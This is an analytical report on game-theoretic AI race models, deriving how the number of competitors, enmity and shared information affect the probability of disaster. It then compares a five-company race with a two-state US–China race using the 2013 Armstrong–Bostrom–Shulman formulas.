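# Number of competitors, enmity and information in AI race models, applied to companies and to rival states

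## What an AI race model is, and the two races compared

An AI race model applies game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Several companies or governments compete to build a very powerful artificial intelligence first, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University, set out the version that many later models build on.

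In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development of new capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Several of his competitors voiced support. One obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that a firm may see no point in holding back because it expects its competitors to carry on regardless. Researchers use race models to work out when that reasoning holds and how much damage it does.

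### Why a race can lower safety

Precautions take time and money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what a careful company has to pay for: collecting and curating data, testing the system, studying its likely social effects, and sometimes new technical research to ensure it is reliable. A company that skips some of this can build sooner. Being first may be very valuable, because the first company can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips and researchers before its rivals.

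Suppose one company reduces its testing to gain a few weeks. Its chance of finishing first rises and everyone else's falls, which gives the others a reason to reduce testing too. Once they do, the first company has lost its advantage and has the same reason to reduce testing again. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. If everyone reduces testing by the same amount, the order of finish stays roughly the same, but every system in the race is more dangerous.

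A laboratory must divide its chips among serving customers, training stronger models and running safety experiments, so using more chips for one job leaves fewer for the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which a laboratory at full speed puts half of its chips into research on stronger models and 5 percent into safety.

An AI race differs from a patent race in its risk of disaster. If a developer loses control of a very capable system, the harm falls on its rivals and on bystanders too, so a developer that cuts corners also puts them at risk. In Gan's model, each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that with enough firms in the market, all of them keep racing even though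 reaching the goal has become a bad bet for each. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Governments face much the same choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may have to trade domestic capability against safety measures that slow its development, particularly if they think other countries are not taking similar measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns more bluntly that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

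A race to the bottom is not inevitable. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but competition does not lead them to abandon safety testing. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers penalise drug companies for their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers can rarely judge how safe a system is. The pressures would presumably be weaker still for a secret government programme, which has no customers to lose. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can often copy the leader's research. Where that is so, developers have little reason to hurry, and there is less pressure to neglect safety.

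### A race between two teams

Take, for example, two equally skilled teams, A and B, that can each be careful or cut corners. A careful team's AI never causes a disaster, while the AI of a team that cuts corners causes one a fifth of the time. If both teams make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one cuts corners, it always finishes first. These odds are illustrative, but the scoring follows Armstrong and colleagues, who count a team's own safe victory as 1 and a disaster as 0. Suppose first that the teams hate each other so much that a rival's safe victory also counts as 0. The table gives each team's average score, with A's first.

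| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If B is careful, A can expect 0.5 by being careful too, or 0.8 by cutting corners and winning for certain. If B cuts corners, A loses and gets nothing by being careful, but can expect 0.4 by cutting corners too. Cutting corners is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both cut corners.

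That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Each team gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent. Both teams can see this, but neither can fix it alone, because a team that went back to being careful would drop from 0.4 to 0.

Suppose the teams are friendlier, and each counts a rival's safe victory as 0.7. If both are careful, each can expect 0.85, halfway between 1 and 0.7. A team that cuts corners while the other is careful gets only 0.8, so mutual care is now an equilibrium. Mutual corner-cutting is still an equilibrium too, because it gives each team 0.68, and a team that became careful on its own would get 0.56. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate this with two friends who prefer different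 coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Either shop is a stable choice once both are there, so where they end up depends on what each expects the other to do.

With five teams and the same mild enmity, each team wins only one time in five if all are careful, and its expected payoff is 0.76. A team that cuts corners alone still expects 0.8, so the five teams won't all stay careful, though two teams could.

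Suppose luck plays a larger part in the race between the two teams that loathe each other, so that a team that cuts corners alone wins 55 percent of the time instead of always. Its expected payoff is then 0.44, compared with 0.5 if it stays careful, so it no longer gains by cutting corners.

### What the parameters mean

The example offers two choices, but in the 2013 model a team can pick any safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's safety level, whatever levels the other teams chose. Later models change what the competitors decide. Roussel and colleagues give a state two options, a pause with a safety level of 1 and a race with a safety level of 0.85, because they think governments tend to make either-or decisions. Fudenberg and Koh have firms choose a speed at every moment, while safety knowledge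 advances at its own steady rate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states decide when to deploy a technology, and whether to use a strong version or a weaker one that they understand better.

The number of competitors is how many teams are trying to build the decisive system first. Enmity measures, from 0 to 1, how bad a rival's safe victory is for a team. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. The friendlier teams in the example had an enmity of 0.3. Stafford and colleagues illustrate the range with the United States building a new weapon. The United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up, whereas Russia might.

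Enmity measures how much a team loses when another team wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call it the opportunity cost of losing the race. Two companies whose founders are good friends would have high enmity if the loser went bankrupt. At the top of the scale, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and nothing is worse. Roussel and colleagues drop that restriction and let a disaster be far worse than defeat, which seems right if the disaster is human extinction.

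Armstrong and colleagues distinguish three cases by what each team knows about capability. Under public information, every team knows how capable all the teams are. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under no information, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought this last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution.

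A team's beliefs about its rival can matter as much as the rival's real position. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some unease lasted until the first test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

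The last two parameters determine how much a team gains by cutting corners. Capability weight is how much skill matters, relative to corner-cutting, in deciding who finishes first. The higher it is, the less a team gains by skimping on precautions. Decisiveness is how likely a small lead in performance is to bring victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers must search through a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one. The 2013 model leaves out luck, so the team with the best combination of skill and corner-cutting always wins. The 55 percent in the example represented a race with low decisiveness.

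Teams also differ in skill. The capability gap is the difference between the leader and the second-place team, and a laggard is any team behind the leader.

### The two races

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races going on at once. One is among around five companies (perhaps just two, and at most a dozen), and the other is between the superpowers, the United States and China. Simplified versions of these races are a natural pair to model.

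The company race has a handful of competitors, for instance five. Enmity is low because each company would much rather win, but would still get most of what it wanted if a rival succeeded safely. Information is close to public because researchers change employers often and take what they know with them, so every company has a fair idea of how far the others have got.

The state race has two competitors. Each government regards the other's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, which puts enmity close to 1. Both programmes are secret, so each government knows its own progress and has to guess at its rival's, which is the private-information case.

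These descriptions are assumptions, and it would take evidence to show whether real companies dislike each other only mildly and whether Washington and Beijing see so little of each other's work. The descriptions also leave out the overlap between the races, since a government's AI programme may consist largely of what its companies build. They do not specify capability weight or decisiveness either. Both depend mostly on the technology, which is the same in the two races, so the fair starting point is to give each parameter the same value in both.

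The question is which race has the higher probability of disaster in equilibrium, according to the models. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra competitors usually add danger, which points to the companies' race as the more dangerous, and that extra enmity always does, which points to the states' race. They find that information adds danger too, which again points to the companies' race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. The answer depends on how large each effect is, which has to be worked out from the formulas.

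### Conditional predictions

The formulas give the winner's approximate safety level for a given number of competitors, level of enmity and amount of knowledge, assuming that each competitor pursues its own interest in the way the model describes. A forecast would also have to say how likely those conditions are. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about equilibria, which show what is stable given the players' incentives but not what any particular player will do.

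Gan's scenario shows how much a race model's results can depend on its assumptions. His three racing laboratories need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, while a common rule on research would stretch this to 69 months. Only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the strength of the contest until racing laboratories choose the research effort that goes with it. Had he assumed a period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would have produced the matching effort. He acknowledges this, writing that his numbers "describe a scenario".

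Most of these models also make a more basic assumption, that the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. They describe their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions".

Some theorists claim even less for models, which is probably too modest in the case of race models. *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein 1991) treats game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. Rubinstein (2026) likens economic models to fables and says he never thought of a model as something one could test or calibrate. But experimenters can have people play a race for money, and if nobody plays anything like the equilibrium, that is evidence against the model.

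His comparison with fables is still useful because it separates the equations from the story told about them. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer describe a game-theoretic model as a formal structure plus a story, and argue that the story helps modellers build the structure, solve it and interpret the result. The company race and the state race can share one set of equations and differ in the story and the numbers. So a reader who doubts a result about the companies may doubt the mathematics, or may accept it but doubt that a company that loses this race would keep most of what it wanted.

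## The original model and its three information cases

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each of n teams draws a capability independently and uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level once, without seeing the others' choices. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race. For instance, a team with capability 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, or 60 percent of full precautions, scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4.

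If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works safely with probability s. The winner then gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with safety level s therefore has an expected payoff of s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses to a rival with the same safety level, so beating that rival raises its expected payoff by es.

The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability counts relative to skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, while the average difference in capability between two teams is μ/3. With μ at 0.5, a reckless team can overtake any rival that takes full precautions. With μ at 6, the average difference is 2, so recklessness usually isn't enough to catch up. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ as how hard the AI is to build relative to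 how hard it is to make fully safe.

### No information

With no information, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Each extra win is worth es, so the benefit is es × ε/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the races that the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

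s = μ/(en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so every team takes full precautions once μ reaches en. All teams choose the same safety level s, so the disaster probability is 1 − s, which equals 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en and zero otherwise.

### Private information

With private information, a team's safety level can depend on its own capability, x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise a team could gain by destroying some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

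A small cut in safety lets a team overtake rivals who are slightly more capable. How many it overtakes depends on how closely the scores are bunched. If safety rises with capability at the rate s′, scores rise only at the rate 1 − s′, so a cut of ε is enough to pass rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher. Setting the value of those extra wins equal to the added risk, and cancelling the common factors, leaves:

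es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

A safety level proportional to x solves this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

The denominator, D, is 1 plus the sum of the team's enmity toward each of its rivals. Stronger teams take more precautions.

To get the disaster probability, average 1 − s(x) over the capabilities the winner might have. The density of the winner's capability is nxⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ, and its average is nμ/(n + 1). If μ is below D, no team reaches full precautions, and the integral gives:

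1 − nμ/((n + 1)D)

If μ is D or more, a disaster is possible only when the winner's capability is below D, which means that every team's is. That happens with probability (D/μ)ⁿ. The average risk in those races is 1/(n + 1), so the disaster probability is:

Dⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ)

Both formulas give 1/(n + 1) when μ equals D, as they should.

### Public information

With public information, the winner's safety depends on the capability gap, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To win, the second-place team would have to go below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses:

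s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The second-place team loses, but it limits how much care the leader can take. Emery-Xu and colleagues give its safety level as (1 − e) times the leader's, which makes the two teams' scores equal. The leader would therefore lose if it took any more care. At an enmity (e) of 1, the second-place team takes no precautions.

The probability that the gap exceeds some value t is (1 − t/μ)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to e and dividing by e gives the winner's average safety, and subtracting that from 1 gives the disaster probability. When μ is below e, it is:

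1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

When μ is e or more, it is:

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

The last term is needed because the leader is already fully safe when the gap is e, so a wider gap adds no safety. The probability never falls to zero, however large μ is, because the top two teams may turn out to be nearly level.

The table gives the disaster probabilities for two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

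| Capability weight μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every column, risk falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then gains a team less. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

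### Why enmity always adds risk

Enmity increases only the benefit of cutting corners, es, so a team that minds losing more will accept more risk to avoid it. With public information, the more the second-place team would gain by overtaking, the more safety the leader has to give up to stay ahead. When μ is 1, increasing the enmity of the two teams in the table from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the disaster probability from 0 to 33 percent with no information, from 56 to 62 percent with private information and from 42 to 56 percent with public information.

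This result also holds in a quite different model by Stafford and colleagues, in which states decide period by period whether to deploy a technology. Most parameters in that model can raise or lower the danger depending on the others, but enmity raises it wherever it has any effect.

In principle, people can also change enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a pledge under which the winner donates part of its prize to good causes. If every team pledges half its prize and values those causes as much as its own profit, the pledge halves the enmity in the formulas. If the teams care less about the causes, enmity falls by less.

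Mild enmity does not guarantee a safe race, though. With two teams, private information and μ at 0.5, the disaster probability falls only to 67 percent as enmity approaches zero. With no information or public information, it falls to zero. Each team would be happy to lose to an equally careful rival, but weaker rivals plan to take fewer precautions, and the scores are so close together that a team that adds a little care loses to one of them. When enmity is exactly zero, full precautions by everyone is also an equilibrium. The slightest enmity removes it, because the weakest teams start to take fewer precautions and the others then have a reason to follow.

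### Why more teams usually add risk

A team that cuts safety bears the added risk only if it wins. With no information, a team in a field of ten wins a tenth of the time, so it bears that risk far less often than a team with one rival. The benefit of a small cut is the same in both races, so safety is inversely proportional to the number of teams. With public information, a larger field puts the top two teams closer together. Their average gap is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five.

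With private information, adding teams affects safety in two opposite ways. Each team takes fewer precautions at any given capability because it has more rivals. But the winner is the best of a larger group, so it is likely to be a strong team that can be careful and still win. When μ is low, the loss of precautions usually matters more. When μ is high, only a weak winner is dangerous, and a large group of teams is very unlikely to contain only weak ones.

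At an enmity of 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five raises the disaster probability from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 percent to about 1 percent if μ is 5. The effect reverses when μ is about 3.8, where both probabilities are around 5 percent, so extra teams reduce the risk only in races that are already fairly safe.

When capability matters little, adding a team can slightly lower the risk, although Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams "certainly" make things worse in this case. Under their formula, adding a team to a field of n lowers the risk if enmity is below 1/(n² + n + 1), which is one seventh for a third team and one thirteenth for a fourth. With enmity at 0.1 and μ at 1, for example, a third team lowers the probability of disaster from 39.4 to 37.5 percent.

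Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful step for anyone who wants fewer teams. A different model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports the general result. In it, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting that pool among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

### Why ignorance is safest

With no information, the disaster probability is never higher than in the other two cases, whatever the values of n, e and μ. One reason is that a team that learns it is strong can't take more than full precautions, while a team that learns it is weak can always take fewer.

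That cannot be the whole explanation, because ignorance is also safer in the table's first row, where μ is so low that no team ever takes full precautions. The other reason is that teams that know they are strong use part of their advantage to be safer, which brings their scores closer to those of weaker teams. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety than it could if everyone took the same precautions, so the cut is more tempting.

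Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that no information is at least as safe as private information, even when luck helps decide the race. But they consider complete ignorance unrealistic because states usually have some idea of how to build the technology they want, so the result is hard to use.

The choice between private and public information is more practical, and which is safer depends on enmity and the capability weight μ. When enmity is below 1 and μ is no greater than e, public information is always safer. When enmity is exactly 1 and μ is at most 1, the two are equally dangerous. As μ grows, private information becomes safer, because a disaster under private information requires every team to be weak, while under public information it requires only that the top two be close. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share what they know when capability weight and enmity are both low,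 and otherwise keep it to themselves. They add that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreements, harder to build.

For two teams with an enmity of up to about 0.6, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once μ passes ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube in place of the first square. At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is 1.67 with the square and 2.42 with the cube. The table supports the square, since public information is already more dangerous when μ is 2.

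### The assumptions, and the later models that drop them

The 2016 journal version of the paper recommends acting on these results only if they ["persist in more realistic models"](S11). 

Armstrong and colleagues suggest several refinements to their model, including fuzzier information, different levels of enmity between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Later authors have taken up some of these.

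In the original model each team chooses its safety level once. Even with public information, when teams know each other's capabilities, they cannot see a rival cut corners and adjust their own safety level. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that questions of monitoring and coordination therefore do not arise. In its model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and the danger grows with the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

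*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with a race over many rounds. In each round, teams choose whether to take precautions, and they split the income from their current products according to speed. A team that skips precautions may be found out and lose that round's income. Stafford and colleagues also drop the single choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity and cap it at 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, though they note that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer the disaster. For rival states, even 1 may be too high. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival state as equal to catastrophe, but lists this among its model's main limitations, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. It adds that if states saw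 defeat as less bad, racing could become more tempting in some cases, because a state that raced and lost would lose less.

Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be far worse than defeat. They give a safe win a value of 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W and a disaster −C. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C changes nobody's choices and gives the original model's payoffs, with an enmity of W/(1 + C). The 2013 formulas therefore still work when a disaster is far worse than defeat, but with a lower enmity. For example, a state has an enmity of 0.2 if it gets nothing from its rival's victory and thinks a disaster would be four times as bad as its own victory would be good. Even a bitterly hostile state has an enmity near 1 only if it thinks a disaster would be hardly worse than defeat.

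Emery-Xu and colleagues let the cost of a disaster differ between competitors. They find that a state that fears disaster takes fewer precautions when its rival fears disaster less than when its rival fears it equally. This still leaves out a company that dreads one rival and doesn't mind another, because the formulas for many teams use a single enmity value, e, for every pair.

The assumption that teams' capabilities are independent is less obvious, and Emery-Xu and colleagues keep it. Real competitors learn from one another through published research, staff who change jobs and spying. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. In the no-information and public-information cases, only differences in capability matter, so any capability that all the teams share cancels out. If half of the range of capability came from a shared pool,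 the race would behave as though μ were half as large. For the two teams in the table, with public information and μ at 2, that would raise the disaster probability from 23 to 42 percent. *The IAEA Solution* links capabilities deliberately by having the leader share some discoveries in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology.

Only the winner's safety level counts in the original model. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's to count as well, since a losing team may run dangerous tests along the way. This makes the race more dangerous because each team bears less of the risk it creates, and the loser, usually the less careful team, adds risk of its own. In the no-information case with two teams and an enmity of 1, counting both teams' precautions equally halves the precautions each team takes.

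If restraint is possible, a reckless loser can also make it more attractive. In the original model somebody always builds the AI, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, gives two sides the option of not building. Its author notes in a comment that if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, then above some level of risk the only equilibrium is for both sides to pause.

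Finally, in the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use a formula in which a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain, and Roussel and colleagues use a similar one. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the safety levels in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model approach those of the 2013 model, which is therefore a limiting case of theirs. When luck matters more, private information can be more dangerous than public information even where the 2013 formulas give the opposite ranking.

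## The two races put into the formulas

Ranking the two races requires numbers, so this report puts illustrative values into the 2013 formulas. Armstrong and colleagues did not publish the calculation below.

The company race has five competitors, an enmity of 0.3 and public information. The state race has two competitors, an enmity of 1 and private information. Both races have the same capability weight, μ.

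### Why these values

Ferguson's central figure is five companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports a number of about that size. It shows four American developers within 25 points of one another on a public leaderboard in March 2026, with two Chinese developers not far behind. An enmity of 0.3 leaves a losing company with 70 percent of the value of winning, perhaps because its customers and shareholders would benefit from the technology no matter who built it.

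Public information is the closest match for the companies because their researchers often move between them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 60 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to three rivals, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The match isn't perfect, because DeepMind holds back some sensitive papers for six months so that competitors can't use them.

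For the states, Roussel and colleagues also assume two players, arguing that very few countries have the computing infrastructure and talent. They set the winner's advantage at 1 for "enemies" and 0.7 for "moderate enemies". These figures equal enmity in the 2013 sense if a disaster is no worse than defeat. An enmity of 1 is therefore extreme, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a reason to doubt it. A country that built human-level AI first would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and it might fail to do so.

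Emery-Xu and colleagues consider private information the most realistic case for states, which guard their secrets. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. AI is less secret, because anyone can test a model once its developer releases it. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Unreleased work is much harder to judge, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress towards the most advanced models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

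### Which race is more dangerous

The table gives the disaster probability in each race.

| Capability weight μ | Five companies | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 83% |
| 1 | 51% | 67% |
| 2 | 31% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 8% |

The state race is more dangerous until μ reaches about 2.14, where both races have a disaster probability of 29 percent. Above that, the company race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues use a μ of 2 for a typical race, "neither especially safe nor especially dangerous", and at that value the two races have almost the same disaster probability.

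When μ is very low, the winner's average safety level is μ/(e(n + 1)), which is μ/1.8 in the company race and μ/3 in the state race. The winning company is therefore about two-thirds more careful than the winning state. With the same enmity, having five companies instead of two halves the winner's average safety level, from μ/0.9 to μ/1.8. But the states' enmity is more than three times as high as the companies', which lowers safety more.

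When μ is high, the risk of disaster depends mainly on how often a dangerous situation arises. A state takes full precautions if its capability is at least 2, so a disaster is possible only if both states fall below 2. When μ is 4, each state falls below 2 half the time, so both do a quarter of the time. The average risk in those races is a third, which makes the overall risk about 8 percent.

Companies are in danger whenever the top two are less than 0.3 apart, however capable both are. With five companies and μ at 4, that happens in 32 percent of races. The average risk in those races is a little over half, so the overall risk is 17 percent. Doubling μ again would roughly halve the companies' risk but cut the states' risk to a quarter. At a μ of 10, the companies' risk is 7 percent and the states' is 1.3 percent.

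### What information contributes

The next table puts each race into all three information cases, with the same numbers of competitors and levels of enmity as before.

| Race and information | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, none | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| States, none | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Companies, private | 81% | 62% | 24% | 1% |
| States, private | 83% | 67% | 33% | 8% |
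| Companies, public | 72% | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| States, public | 83% | 67% | 42% | 23% |

The ranking reverses at 2.14 only because the companies know one another's progress and the states don't. If both races had the same kind of information, the company race would never be the more dangerous one, and if the companies and the states both kept their progress secret, it would be safer at every value of μ.

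Secrecy isn't always safer for the companies. When μ is 1, shared knowledge lowers their risk from 62 to 51 percent, because most of them learn that they aren't the leader and stop taking extreme risks to win. When μ is 2, it raises their risk from 24 to 31 percent. At that level, a strong company that can't see its rivals takes full or nearly full precautions, but one that sees a close rival cuts them.

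For the states, public information doesn't change the stronger state's average safety level until μ passes 1. With private information and an enmity of 1, a state's safety level is half its capability. The stronger state's average capability is 2μ/3, so its average safety level is μ/3. With public information, its safety level equals its lead over the other state, which also averages μ/3. Once μ is above 1, the lead can exceed 1, but the safety level can't, so the average safety level falls below μ/3. With private information, this cap has no effect until μ passes 2.

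CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to human-level AI and the performance of the most advanced systems. If Beijing did the same, the state race would move towards public information. By these formulas, that would not reduce the risk at a μ of 1 and would raise it from 33 to 42 percent at a μ of 2. Tracking might still be worthwhile for reasons outside the model, such as checking that the other side is keeping an agreement.

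### Changing the level of enmity

If the companies disliked losing twice as much, with an enmity of 0.6, their disaster probabilities would be 86, 72, 51 and 31 percent at the four values of μ. The company race would then be more dangerous than the state race at every value.

Three of those figures also appear in the first table, one row higher. With public information, the risk depends on μ and e only through their ratio, so doubling enmity has the same effect as halving the capability weight. This is because a company with twice the enmity will cut corners to close a capability gap twice as wide.

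The value assumed for the companies' enmity is therefore important, and 0.6 isn't unreasonable for a company that expects to lose most of its customers and staff to the winner.

Lowering the states' enmity to 0.7, which makes them "moderate enemies", still leaves them with a risk of 61 percent when μ is 1, well above the companies' 51 percent. But the μ above which the companies' race is riskier falls from 2.14 to about 1.6, and at an enmity of 0.5 it falls to about 1.3.

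A state's enmity could be even lower if a disaster means human extinction. A state that thinks a disaster would be four times as bad as its own victory would be good has an enmity of 0.2. At that enmity, the states' risks are 72, 44, 12 and 3 percent, so the state race is no more dangerous than the company race at any of the four values.

The companies should get the same adjustment as the states, because they have reason to fear extinction too. If their 0.3 was also measured on a scale where disaster counts as no worse than total defeat, the adjustment divides it by five, to 0.06. The companies' risk at a μ of 1 then falls to 14 percent, compared with 44 percent for the states. At a μ of 4 both races are fairly safe, with a risk of just under 4 percent for the companies and 3 percent for the states.

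### Changing the number of companies

At a μ of 1, cutting the number of companies from five to three lowers their risk from 51 to 37 percent. The average gap between the top two widens from a sixth of μ to a quarter. With three companies, the ranking reverses at a higher μ, about 3.2.

At the ends of Ferguson's range, two companies would have a risk of 27 percent at a μ of 1, and twelve would have a risk of 75 percent, above the states' 67 percent. The companies' risk is slightly lower than that of the two hostile states with eight companies and slightly higher with nine.

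So a reader who accepts mild enmity and low capability weight can still conclude that the company race is more dangerous, but only if they assume about twice as many serious competitors as in the main example.

### The break-even enmity

The level of enmity at which a race between five companies is as dangerous as one between two states with an enmity of 1 depends on what the competitors know.

If the competitors have no information, the disaster probability is 1 − μ/(en). The number of competitors, n, and their enmity, e, appear only as the product en, so the two races are equally dangerous when en is the same for both. It is 2 for the states and 5e for five companies, which is also 2 when the companies' enmity is 0.4.

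Doubling the number of teams halves the cost of a small cut in safety, and doubling enmity doubles the benefit, so either change has the same effect. The main example has a product of 1.5 for the companies and 2 for the states, which is why the companies are safer when nobody knows anything. (Once μ reaches 2, both races are fully safe at the break-even enmity.)

If both races have private information, the product no longer determines which race is riskier. For μ up to 2, the companies' risk is 1 − 5μ/(6(4e + 1)) and the states' is 1 − μ/3. These are equal when e is 0.375. A company's enmity toward its four rivals then totals 1.5, while a state's enmity toward its only rival is 1. The risks are still equal because the best of five competitors is likely to be stronger, and so more careful, than the best of two.

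If the companies have public information and the states have private information, as in the main example, the companies' risk at low μ is 1 − μ/(6e) and the states' risk is 1 − μ/3. The two risks are equal when e is 0.5. This break-even enmity stays at exactly 0.5 for μ up to 0.5, then starts to fall.

| Capability weight μ | Both races private | Companies public, states private |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
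| 1 | 0.375 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

If the companies' enmity is above the break-even figure in the table, their race is more dangerous than the states'. In the right-hand column this figure never exceeds 0.5, so companies with enmity above 0.5 have the more dangerous race at any μ. No enmity above zero keeps the companies' race safer at every μ, because the break-even figure shrinks towards zero.

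In the middle column, the result is reversed. Five companies are unlikely all to be weak, so they can be more hostile than two states without making the race more dangerous. When μ is above about 7.3, five companies would be safer than two states at the same level of enmity.

### Companies inside states

The main comparison treats the two races separately, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes simultaneous competition among firms and among countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two states but notes that private companies and smaller countries may also be competitors.

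With private information, the 2013 approach can handle a simple version of the combined race. Suppose two countries have three companies each, and each company has an enmity of 0.3 toward each of its two domestic rivals and 1 toward each of its three foreign ones. Its total enmity is 3.6, and adding 1 gives a D of 4.6. At the four values of μ, the disaster probabilities are then 91, 81, 63 and 25 percent, all higher than in either of the original races.

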